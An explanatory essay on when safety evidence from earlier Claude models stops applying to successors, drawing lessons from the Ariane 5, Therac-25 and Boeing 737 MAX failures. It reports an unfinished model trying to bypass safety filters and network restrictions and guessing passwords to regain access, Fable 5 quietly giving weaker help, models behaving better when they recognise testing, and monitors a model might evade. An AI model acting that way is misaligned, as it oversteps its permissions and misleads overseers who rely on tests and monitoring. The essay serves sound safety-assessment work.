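# When safety evidence from earlier AI models stops applying to their successors

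## What it means to rely on an earlier model's safety record

An AI model's safety record is what people have learned about its behaviour from testing it and observing it in use. The companies that build the most capable models now release new ones every few weeks or months, and part of their argument that a new model is safe rests on evidence from earlier ones. For example, if an earlier model failed to produce a working cyberattack when testers asked for one, or was in public use for several months without serious trouble, the developer may reason that its successor will be no less safe.

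Engineers in older industries face the same question whenever they put a proven part into a new machine, and some of their safety standards specify when past use of a component can replace other evidence. The question is harder for AI in one respect. Engineers can usually list the differences between two versions of a valve or a flight computer, but nobody can tell from the billions of numbers in a trained model which of its behaviours differ from its predecessor's. People have to find out by testing and using the model.

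### What changes between two models

Developers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data, and its size and data largely determine what it can do. In fine-tuning, further training shapes it into an assistant with particular habits. The developer then connects tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, adds filters and monitoring, and decides who may use it. Any of these can change between releases, and several often change together.

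The public learns little about how training changes from one model to the next. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, publishes long documents about each release, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the training in a few general sentences. According to the card, Anthropic trained the model on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated, then fine-tuned it towards the values the company wants. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such documents closely, reported no meaningful difference between the training section for the company's November models and earlier versions.

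The models themselves had changed a good deal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the public version, compares that model's scores with those of Fable 5.1. The score rose from 27.6% to 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, and from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work. On a test of operating a computer, it rose only from 83.5% to 89.3%. A buyer could not have known from the 0.1 change in the version number which scores had more than doubled and which had risen modestly.

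Product names can also mislead. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards (protections around a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests) in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and organisations must apply to use it. A product can also change while its name stays the same. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it gave weaker help with some AI research without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic made the model refuse such requests openly or pass them to a less capable model, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic later revised Fable 5's biology safeguards as well, so anyone who tested Fable 5 in its first week tested a somewhat different product from the one sold later.

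At launch, Fable 5 passed certain questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5.2 still sends flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 in most applications, so what testers learned about Opus 4.8 applies directly to how the new product answers those questions.

A model's safety record also depends on who used it. Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and supplied it to cyber defenders through Project Glasswing. On 9 June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model of the same class for the general public. Engineers call the mix of inputs, users, tools and conditions that a system meets in use its operating profile. A few months of use by vetted security teams covers one operating profile, so it is weak evidence about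 what happens when anyone with an account can try the model on anything.

### Safety claims and the evidence for them

A safety claim is a specific statement about a system, such as "it cannot do X" or "it will not do Y", that someone relies on to make a decision. Different claims need different evidence.

"Cannot" is a claim about capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries or when testers push it to try. A low test score supports that claim only if the testers gave the model every chance to succeed. The Opus 5 system card describes one capability test, ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build an attack on the flaw. Software grades how far it gets, up to running arbitrary code. Anthropic switched off its usual safeguards for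 the test, and in half of the set-up a program told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early.

"Will not" is a claim about propensity, what a model tends to do in a given situation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the company's main test of propensity, an automated audit that puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios and checks for conduct such as overstepping the limits it was given. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than it would elsewhere. This problem affects capability tests too, but less. Anthropic saw raised levels of evaluation awareness in Opus 5, but thought it unlikely that this had seriously affected its conclusions.

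A third kind of claim is that the model's protective filter will block forbidden help, whatever the model is capable of. Testers check this with safeguard tests, in which they try to get such help past the filter. They also count how many harmless requests it blocks by mistake.

The remaining evidence is the operating record, which covers how a system has behaved in real use and how failures would have been noticed. Before a public release, this record comes mostly from use by the developer's own staff. Monitoring of Opus 5 inside Anthropic caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. In one case, an unfinished version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. The operating record is valuable because it can include situations like this, which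 scripted tests probably would not. However, the 0.01% figure counts only the attempts that monitoring caught, so without an estimate of how many it missed, the figure is a lower limit on how often they happen.

### How developers put the evidence together

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why it believes a system is safe enough to use in a particular way, and gives the evidence for each step. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence behind the arguments, and the scope within which these hold. Readers are supposed to treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

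When a new model arrives, the most important part of a safety case is its scope. A safety case covers one system in one setting and rests on assumptions that can stop being true. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and for a limited amount of extra training. Once the system reaches those limits, the developer must write a new safety case. A lapse condition is a stated circumstance like this, in which an assessment no longer covers a model.

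AI developers publish their reasoning in less formal documents. A system card describes the tests run on one model and comes out when that model is released. A risk report comes out periodically and assesses the total risk from all of a developer's models. Anthropic publishes both, and each system card explains how the new model changes the conclusions of the latest risk report. The new model's assessment therefore consists largely of differences from that report, and it can be no sounder than the report itself.

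Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument on numbered claims, one of which is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. (Misalignment means that a model pursues ends its developers did not intend.) This is a continuity argument, the inference that a new model probably behaves like its predecessors because its makers built it in a similar way. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

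### Why developers lean on old evidence

The most obvious reason to rely on an earlier model's record is that some of the best tests need people who are hard to find. In some, experts spend days trying to get dangerous help from a model. Others, called uplift trials, measure how much better volunteers do a task with the model than without it. Anthropic ran neither kind of test on Opus 5 for chemical and biological weapons. It had already assessed Mythos 5, judged Opus 5 less capable in this field, and relied on automated tests for the rest.

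The automated tests did not settle which model was weaker. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a test of practical virology knowledge, and their scores were close on most of the other tests. Anthropic therefore used further evidence, including a small experiment that gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 produced all 30. Opus 5 had two attempts. In one it produced 17 unranked designs and gave up on part of the goal, and in the other it produced nothing because it got stuck checking its own work. Anthropic had seen the same habit in other tasks, so its judgement that Opus 5 was weaker may well be right. But the detailed comparison consists of three runs, two of them on an early version of Opus 5, and Anthropic relied partly on this comparison when it decided to leave out every trial with human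 participants.

Anthropic uses this kind of reasoning across the Claude family. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, both note that the new model does not go beyond a stronger one already assessed. Anthropic still rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnets.

When a safety assessment relies on an earlier model's record, later doubts about that model weaken it too. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low, partly because Opus 5 was no more capable than Fable 5 and its tendencies were no more worrying. By 1 September, in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised the rating to low, citing its increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Any conclusion that relied on the earlier confidence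 in Fable 5 then needed to be reexamined.

The other reason is that a new model has no record of public use on the day it comes out, and at the present pace there is hardly time to build one before its successor arrives. The dates for Anthropic's two most capable model lines in 2026 follow.

| Release | Date | Days since the previous model in the line |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | |
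| Opus 5 | 24 July | 57 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 60 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |

At these intervals, a developer that waited for a full year of experience with one model would release four to six successors in the meantime. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that Fable 5 was not on the market for the full 84 days, because government directives took it off for a while. If a serious failure occurs at random about once a year, the chance that it does not appear in 84 days is roughly four in five.

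Heavy use partly makes up for this. A popular model handles so many conversations that a fault visible within a single conversation can surface in days. Heavy use is much less help in revealing harm that takes months to appear, or misuse by people who need time to learn what the model is good for.

### Two opposite errors

One error is to rely on evidence that no longer applies. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete attacks, and Opus 5, which followed 57 days later, produced 99. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity and attributed the gain to general improvement, so even someone who knew the aims of the training would have had no warning. Anyone who still assumed that an Opus model could rarely build a working attack would have been badly wrong by the end of July. Anthropic did test again, and gave Opus 5 safeguards similar to those of Fable 5.

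The opposite error, which looks like caution, is to discard evidence that still holds. Testers have limited hours, and proving old results again leaves them less time to test what is new. Discarding the evidence also loses useful knowledge. When outside teams used Mythos 5.2 on hard biology problems, Anthropic saw a weakness it knew from previous models, which overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work. A tester who knows about this weakness can check for it and notice when it disappears.

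A single protection often needs both kinds of care. The cybersecurity filter on Opus 5 has two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity and flags suspicious exchanges, and a separate model helps decide whether to block them. Anthropic took the filter over from Fable 5 with one change, which lets users look for flaws in source code. Earlier tests of the separate model are probably still good evidence of how it judges a given exchange. The probe depends on the internal activity of the particular model it monitors, so its accuracy on Fable 5 is a poor guide to its accuracy on Opus 5 until someone checks. The earlier results also don't cover the new exception for finding flaws in source code.

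The assessor first lists the safety claims and what each depends on, since no one can tell when a claim with unstated conditions has lapsed. If a claim relies on past use, the assessor next checks whether the operating record is good enough to count and calculates how much confidence it can give. The assessor then compares the behaviour of the old and new models directly, and checks that the tests still measure what they used to. Anthropic dropped one cybersecurity test for Opus 5 because of saturation, meaning that the best models had come so close to full marks that the test no longer showed differences between models. The continuity argument comes after these checks because it is easy to believe, and an assessor should know what the direct evidence supports before relying on resemblance between the models. The assessor can then decide what to test again and what has to happen before release.

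## Three accidents involving reused designs

Other industries have had serious accidents after reusing a proven design in a new product, and investigators have explained several of them in detail. The three accidents here involved a rocket, a radiotherapy machine and an airliner. Each time, the earlier product had a good record, but the new one differed from it in a way that the record did not cover and that someone could have checked in advance.

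### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. An inertial reference system measured which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving, and the main computer used these measurements to steer by swivelling the engine nozzles. The developers had taken this system, including its software, almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. They fitted two units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby.

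There was good evidence that the unit was reliable. It had never failed in this way in service on Ariane 4, and the equipment tests covered conditions harsher than engineers expected on Ariane 5. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the programme presumably didn't change the software because people thought it unwise to do so when it worked well on Ariane 4.

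As a result, the new rocket carried a function it did not need. Before launch, part of the software aligns the unit by working out which way is down and which is north. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, this let the launch team restart it without repeating a normal alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. Launch teams had used this option once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and no use for the option, but the function still ran during its flight.

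Ariane 5 also flew a different trajectory, building up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The alignment software calculated a value related to that velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The developers had found seven variables whose conversion could fail, and they protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For this variable, the belief was correct on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

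About 37 seconds into the sequence, the value passed the limit in the standby unit, and the software shut down the processor, as its specification required. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, in which a healthy spare can take over, but both units contained the same design error. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the airflow, and the aerodynamic forces broke it up.

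A ground test could have caught the error. Engineers could have fed the unit simulated acceleration signals from a predicted Ariane 5 flight while a turntable reproduced the rotation. They also had a facility that simulated complete flights, and they originally planned to include the real units in it. In 1992 they decided to use software stand-ins instead, partly because they considered the units fully qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for this decision, but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that separate qualification or previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

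More successful Ariane 4 flights would have made people more confident in the unit without testing the condition that destroyed Ariane 5, because the value could not reach the limit on Ariane 4. An assessor should therefore ask whether the range of inputs has changed before counting past successes.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state company. AECL installed eleven, and six patients received massive overdoses from them between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' records.

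AECL started with the Therac-6 program and added routines from the Therac-20 to handle electron beams. Both machines were versions of older equipment that hospitals had used without a computer. The computer made them more convenient to operate, and the hardware safety devices stayed in place.

The software had therefore already been in use for years, and AECL relied on this in its safety analysis of March 1983. The company assumed that simulator testing and field use had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining errors out of the analysis. It still assigned a probability of one in 100 billion to the event "Computer selects wrong energy", without explaining the number. At a meeting with users, AECL's quality assurance manager said that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. US regulators did not require full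 approval because they accepted the machine as substantially equivalent to products already on sale.

The hardware around the software had changed. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from operating in an unsafe state, and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied on software to do much of their work.

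The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because the beam had to produce X-rays by hitting a target, and a filter then absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the beam ran at X-ray strength while the turntable was not in the X-ray position, the patient would receive a huge dose.

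On 21 March 1986, in Tyler, Texas, the operator of a radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine needed about 8 seconds to set its magnets, but the software checked for corrections only at the start of that time. An experienced operator could make a correction and return to the bottom of the screen within the 8 seconds. The turntable then moved to the electron position, while the beam kept its X-ray settings.

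The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the one the operator had requested. She was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. Her patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. Staff had treated more than 500 people with the same machine over the two years before the accident. Three weeks after the accident, the operator made the same correction with another patient, who also died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could reproduce the error at will, and found that it depended on how fast she typed.

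News of the Tyler accidents led Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, to examine his Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students began to use the machine, it blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times in a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. Borger found that the students were triggering the same software error by correcting their entries in unusual ways. The Therac-20's protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the worst result was a blown fuse.

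The Therac-20's record of avoiding such injuries was therefore evidence only about its software and hardware protection combined. AECL reused the software in the Therac-25 without all of that protection, so the record no longer applied. An assessor has to ask whether something that has since been removed prevented failures in the past.

The obvious check would have been a hazard analysis that included software. AECL could also have asked Therac-20 users how often the protective circuits tripped and investigated why, because each blown fuse meant the software had failed. Apparently nobody at the company made the connection, and its quality assurance manager did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. Leveson and Turner concluded that reusing software does not guarantee safety, because safety is a property of the whole system in which the software runs.

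Fixing that error would not have been enough either. In January 1987, a different software error at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, let the beam come on while the turntable was in the position for aligning the patient. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86. An AECL manager believed the changes planned after Tyler, including new hardware protection, would have prevented this accident, but the company had not yet installed them.

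Staff in Yakima had already seen unexplained burns on another patient in December 1985. They did not suspect an overdose, partly because AECL had recently modified the machine and claimed that it was now at least 100,000 times safer. AECL had made the modification after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, which it attributed to a faulty switch without ever reproducing the fault.

Independent protection can also disappear less visibly than it did on the Therac-25. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use. An assessor who finds the old interlock still in place should therefore check whether it works independently of the software.

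### Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of a design first approved in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

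The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approved the MAX by amending the existing 737 certificate. Under its Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to assess only the parts of an aircraft that it changes and the parts that those changes affect. This saves a lot of work when a change is confined to one area, but someone first has to identify correctly what the change affects.

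Two reused elements mattered in the crashes. The sensors that measure angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, came unchanged from the previous generation of the 737. The other element was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that can push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface at the tail. Boeing had used an earlier version of MCAS on a military tanker.

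The tanker was one reason Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as "new or novel", according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review's specialists, from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing had also reused parts of the previous 737's safety assessment without sufficient evaluation. It had kept its assumptions about how pilots would respond to a faulty angle-of-attack sensor without formally validating them for an aircraft with MCAS.

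During the MAX's development, Boeing first wanted MCAS for certain turns at high speed. It carried out a failure analysis on Revision C of the software requirements, which, like the tanker's version, contained only high-speed values. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall, in which the wing loses lift, so Boeing added low-speed values in Revision D. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the additions did not require a new assessment. Christopher Hart, the review's chair, described a change from a "relatively benign system" to a "much more aggressive" one in his letter to the FAA.

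The unchanged sensors had also become more important, because a false reading from one of them could now make MCAS push the nose down. The approval process covered changes and the parts they affected. MCAS depended on the sensors but did not affect them, so they were left out of the review.

Boeing expected pilots to deal with an unwanted MCAS activation in about four seconds. MCAS moves the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move it 1.08 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting these figures. The three-second allowance dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and test pilots know which fault is coming. Boeing also assumed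 that several activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would restore the aircraft's balance after each.

On the Lion Air flight, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to hold it up. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS did this four times in about six minutes. Both crews were also dealing with other warnings, and Boeing's operating manual did not describe MCAS.

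The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them which switches would cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not know that cutting the power had worked.

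A fresh hazard analysis of Revision D could have caught the danger if it had covered the whole aircraft and considered a single faulty sensor separately. Boeing had analysed the loss of one sensor combined with false readings from the other. It already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it introduced MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that future assessments cover the areas that affect a change as well as those the change affects, which would have included the sensors. The first three safety issues listed in the FAA's (2022) summary of its own review of the aircraft were the use of a single sensor, the repeated MCAS commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

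Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, which worked well enough for self-contained changes. But following it did not show that the old assessment still described the aircraft on sale. An assessor has to ask whether the design changed after the assessment, and should check that each analysis covers the version people will use.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

All three questions apply to AI models. The range of inputs changes when a developer gives a model to new users or connects it to new tools, as it did when Anthropic moved from vetted security teams to the general public. More capable models probably also receive a wider range of inputs, because people give them longer and harder tasks.

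A filter can hide a model's failures, as the Therac-20's circuits hid its software error. A clean record behind a strong filter is therefore evidence about the model and filter together. A few months without incidents for Fable 5.2 would not be enough to show that Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, is safe. The developer would also have to check what Fable's filters had blocked. Like the blown fuses in Chicago, blocked requests and answers may point to a hidden fault, although many will be false alarms.

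Developers often test a model before finishing its training, as Anthropic did with Opus 5 in its protein-design comparison. The results may still be good evidence about the finished model, but only if the developer has reason to think later training did not affect the ability tested.

Ariane's standby unit failed as well as the active one because both ran software with the same error. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board pointed out that software expresses a detailed design and does not fail in the way a mechanical part does. A second copy therefore offers no protection against an error in the design. A developer that uses a model to monitor a copy of itself, or a close relative, may have the same problem, because both could miss the same things.

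The comparison weakens when the assessor tries to answer the questions. Ariane's developers could list seven vulnerable variables and work out the largest value each could hold. Nobody can produce such a list for a trained model, because its developers never wrote down rules for most of what it does. An assessor can describe how the new users and tasks differ from the old ones, but cannot look up the point at which the model's behaviour will change.

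Reused code also stays the same until someone edits it. The Therac-25 had the same error as the Therac-20, and a programmer could find and correct it. Training a new model can alter any behaviour, including behaviour nobody meant to change, so a fault may disappear or a good behaviour may be lost. This makes it hard to apply anything like the Changed Product Rule inside the model, though the rule can still work for surrounding parts that have stayed the same, such as a filter or a tool. For the model itself, a better starting point is what the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended for aircraft, which is to assume that a change affects the whole product until someone shows otherwise.

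Testing is easier for AI developers in one way, because they can give an old and a new model the same thousands of tasks, with the filters on and then off, before anyone outside the company uses either. No laboratory could reproduce all the accelerations of an Ariane flight. But a model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is not a problem with a guidance unit on a test bench.

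Engineers traced the Ariane failure to an assumption about one variable. The partners had agreed on it, but an outside reviewer could not easily have found it in the documents. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that the programme identify every implicit assumption in its flight software and check it against the restrictions on the equipment's use. AI developers cannot read a model's assumptions from its weights, the numbers set during training, but they can write down the assumptions in their own argument that the model is safe.

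## Listing what each safety claim depends on

An assessor needs a list of safety claims to decide whether old evidence still applies. For each claim, the list states what the claim depends on, what change would invalidate it and what evidence would restore it. The best time to write the list is when the developer first assesses a model, because people who are about to release its successor have a reason to find that nothing important has changed.

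### Dividing a safety case into claims

Most safety cases reach conclusions too broad to check in one step. In its August 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. It supports this with four narrower claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the processes that produced the current models, and the results of the alignment assessment.

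These four claims stop applying at different times. The claim about the training process lapses as soon as a new process replaces it, and each new model needs its own alignment assessment. The lessons from adversarially designed training may stay relevant for several releases, as long as the new models are similar enough to those in the experiments. Anthropic rates none of the four more strongly than "unlikely", so the "very unlikely" in the main claim depends on their combination. If one lapses, the assessor has to check whether the others are enough to support that rating.

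Dependencies are easiest to miss in the step from evidence to claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published AI safety argument for placing evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence supported that claim.

*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of listing what a safety claim depends on. The claim is that whenever an alarm occurs, the software eventually reaches a safe state. Engineers check this with a program that searches a formal description of the software for violations. The claim then depends on three things being true: the formal specification correctly expresses the claim, the search found no violations, and a clean search is enough to conclude that there are none.

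An AI capability test has the same structure. The test has to measure the dangerous ability, the model has to score low, and the low score has to mean that the model can't do the task. Testers record the score, but they are less likely to write down why they believe a low score means inability. A new prompting technique could undermine that belief without changing the recorded score.

Murphy and colleagues also state that engineers can show a property holds across a range of situations by showing that it holds in each of several subsets, but only if the subsets together cover the whole range. Suppose a developer has assessed a model separately for conversation, programming and web browsing, then connects its successor to laboratory equipment. All three assessments might still be correct for the new model, but they would no longer support the claim that it is safe in every use.

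One software tool works out which parts of a safety argument a product change affects. Its developers tried it on a family of medical devices. The tool relies on engineers to label which features each part of the product belongs to. A trained model has no such labels, so an assessor will have to mark many entries in the list of dependencies as unknown until someone tests the new model.

The table gives a typical entry for five kinds of claim.

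| Kind of claim | What it depends on | What would end it | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit: "it cannot build a working cyberattack" | The test measures the ability, testers got the model's best effort, and users have no better tools than the testers had | A higher score, a better prompting method, new tools or a more capable model | New tests, or a comparison with an assessed model that is stronger in the same field |
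| Propensity: "it will not exceed the limits it was given" | The fine-tuning, and an audit that resembles real use and that the model does not treat differently | New fine-tuning, a serious incident or greater evaluation awareness | A new audit of the finished model |
| Safeguard: "the filter will block forbidden help" | The filter's version and settings, the skill of attackers, and how much harm a missed request can do | A change in settings, a new way round the filter or a more capable model behind it | New attacks on the model and filter together, and stricter settings if necessary |
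| Reliability of oversight: "we would notice misbehaviour" | Reasoning that people can read, monitors that the model cannot evade, and reviewers with enough time and knowledge | Less readable reasoning, a model better at hiding its actions, or fewer reviewers | Tests in which the new model tries to evade the monitors, and more human review |
| Conditions of use: "it runs only in a sealed environment" | Access rules and technical barriers that work against this model | New users or tools, or a breach of the barrier | A repaired and tested barrier, or an assessment of the wider use |

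Feakins and colleagues stress that safety engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. Engineers also keep hazard logs to track unresolved hazards. An assessor can use the list of claims in the same way and update it after incidents, research findings and new releases.

### Comparing a model with one already assessed

Reassuring evidence about capability carries over from a stronger model to a weaker one. If testers try hard to get a strong model to design a certain weapon and it cannot, a model that is weaker at everything the task requires probably cannot either, unless it has better tools. The same result gives little reassurance about an even stronger model. But if a weak model can do something harmful, an assessor should assume that a stronger one can too.

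Models have to be compared in the field that the safety claim is about. *Parv Mahajan's Shortform* accepts that Opus 5 was probably less dangerous than Mythos 5 in biology, but calls it deeply flawed for Anthropic to infer this from Opus 5 being weaker in general, given how close the automated test scores were. Overall capability is a kind of average, so a model that is weaker overall can still be as good in the field that matters.

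Product lines are an even less reliable guide. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Sonnet 5 scored 10.3% and Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), the new model's cybersecurity capabilities are comparable to those of Opus 5, so it became the first Sonnet to launch with cyber safeguards like those on the company's most capable models. A list entry that tied these safeguards to a level of cyber capability would still have been correct after the release, unlike one stating that Sonnet models did not need them.

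In its September 2026 biology assessment of Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, but not as able to replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. Its results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the same threshold. Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, so Anthropic could not simply reason that a weaker model must fall below the threshold because a stronger one did. The judgement therefore depends heavily on the weaknesses that remain.

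An assessor would list this claim as depending on the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1 and on the shared weaknesses being serious enough to stop Opus 5.5 from replacing an expert. The claim would lapse if new evidence overturned the judgement about Mythos 5.1, or if someone found prompts or software that overcame the weaknesses. New trials in which experts work with Opus 5.5 itself could restore the claim.

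The earlier judgement was not very firm. In June, Anthropic found the question much less clear for Mythos 5 than for previous models, and it reached its conclusion in the Mythos 5.1 system card with some uncertainty. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also supports the conclusion, but notes that it relied on few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

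The reviewers also thought that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, might underestimate the model. The test allowed the model a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), which would cost about $50, while the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources. If a larger budget would have raised the score substantially, the conclusion about Mythos 5.1 is weaker than it looks, and so is any conclusion about a later model that relies on it.

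Comparing each model only with the most recent one can also hide gradual change, because several steps that each seem modest could add up to a large one. In the exercise with biology teams and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. An assessor should therefore also compare every new model with one fixed earlier model.

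### Keeping a filter when the model changes

A filter that reads only the text of a conversation may work equally well with a new model, but the harm it has to prevent can grow. The expected harm from misuse is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that get past the filter, multiplied by the average harm each of those does. If the filter misses 1% of attempts and the new model makes each successful attempt three times as harmful, the miss rate would have to fall to about 0.33% to keep the expected harm the same, assuming the number of attempts doesn't change.

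For Opus 5.5, Anthropic kept the expanded biological safeguards from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which fits its judgement that biological capability had changed only modestly. Opus 5.5 matched or beat both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cybersecurity evaluation in the system card. Anthropic kept its Opus 5 cybersecurity policy but temporarily widened the safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's protections.

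A filter with a wider margin usually blocks more harmless requests too, and Anthropic is working to reduce these false alarms. An assessor should record which setting each safeguard test used. If testers measured the filter's resistance to jailbreaks with the wider margin, that result will no longer apply when Anthropic narrows the margin.

A filter that worked well behind a model that refused most malicious requests may also have to catch more of them behind Opus 5.5, which refuses fewer. When tested as an agent with the extra production safeguards switched off, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated.

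A safeguard can also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed the model's safeguards in August 2026 so that they blocked about 85% fewer requests. The aim was to reduce false alarms, and the safeguards still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

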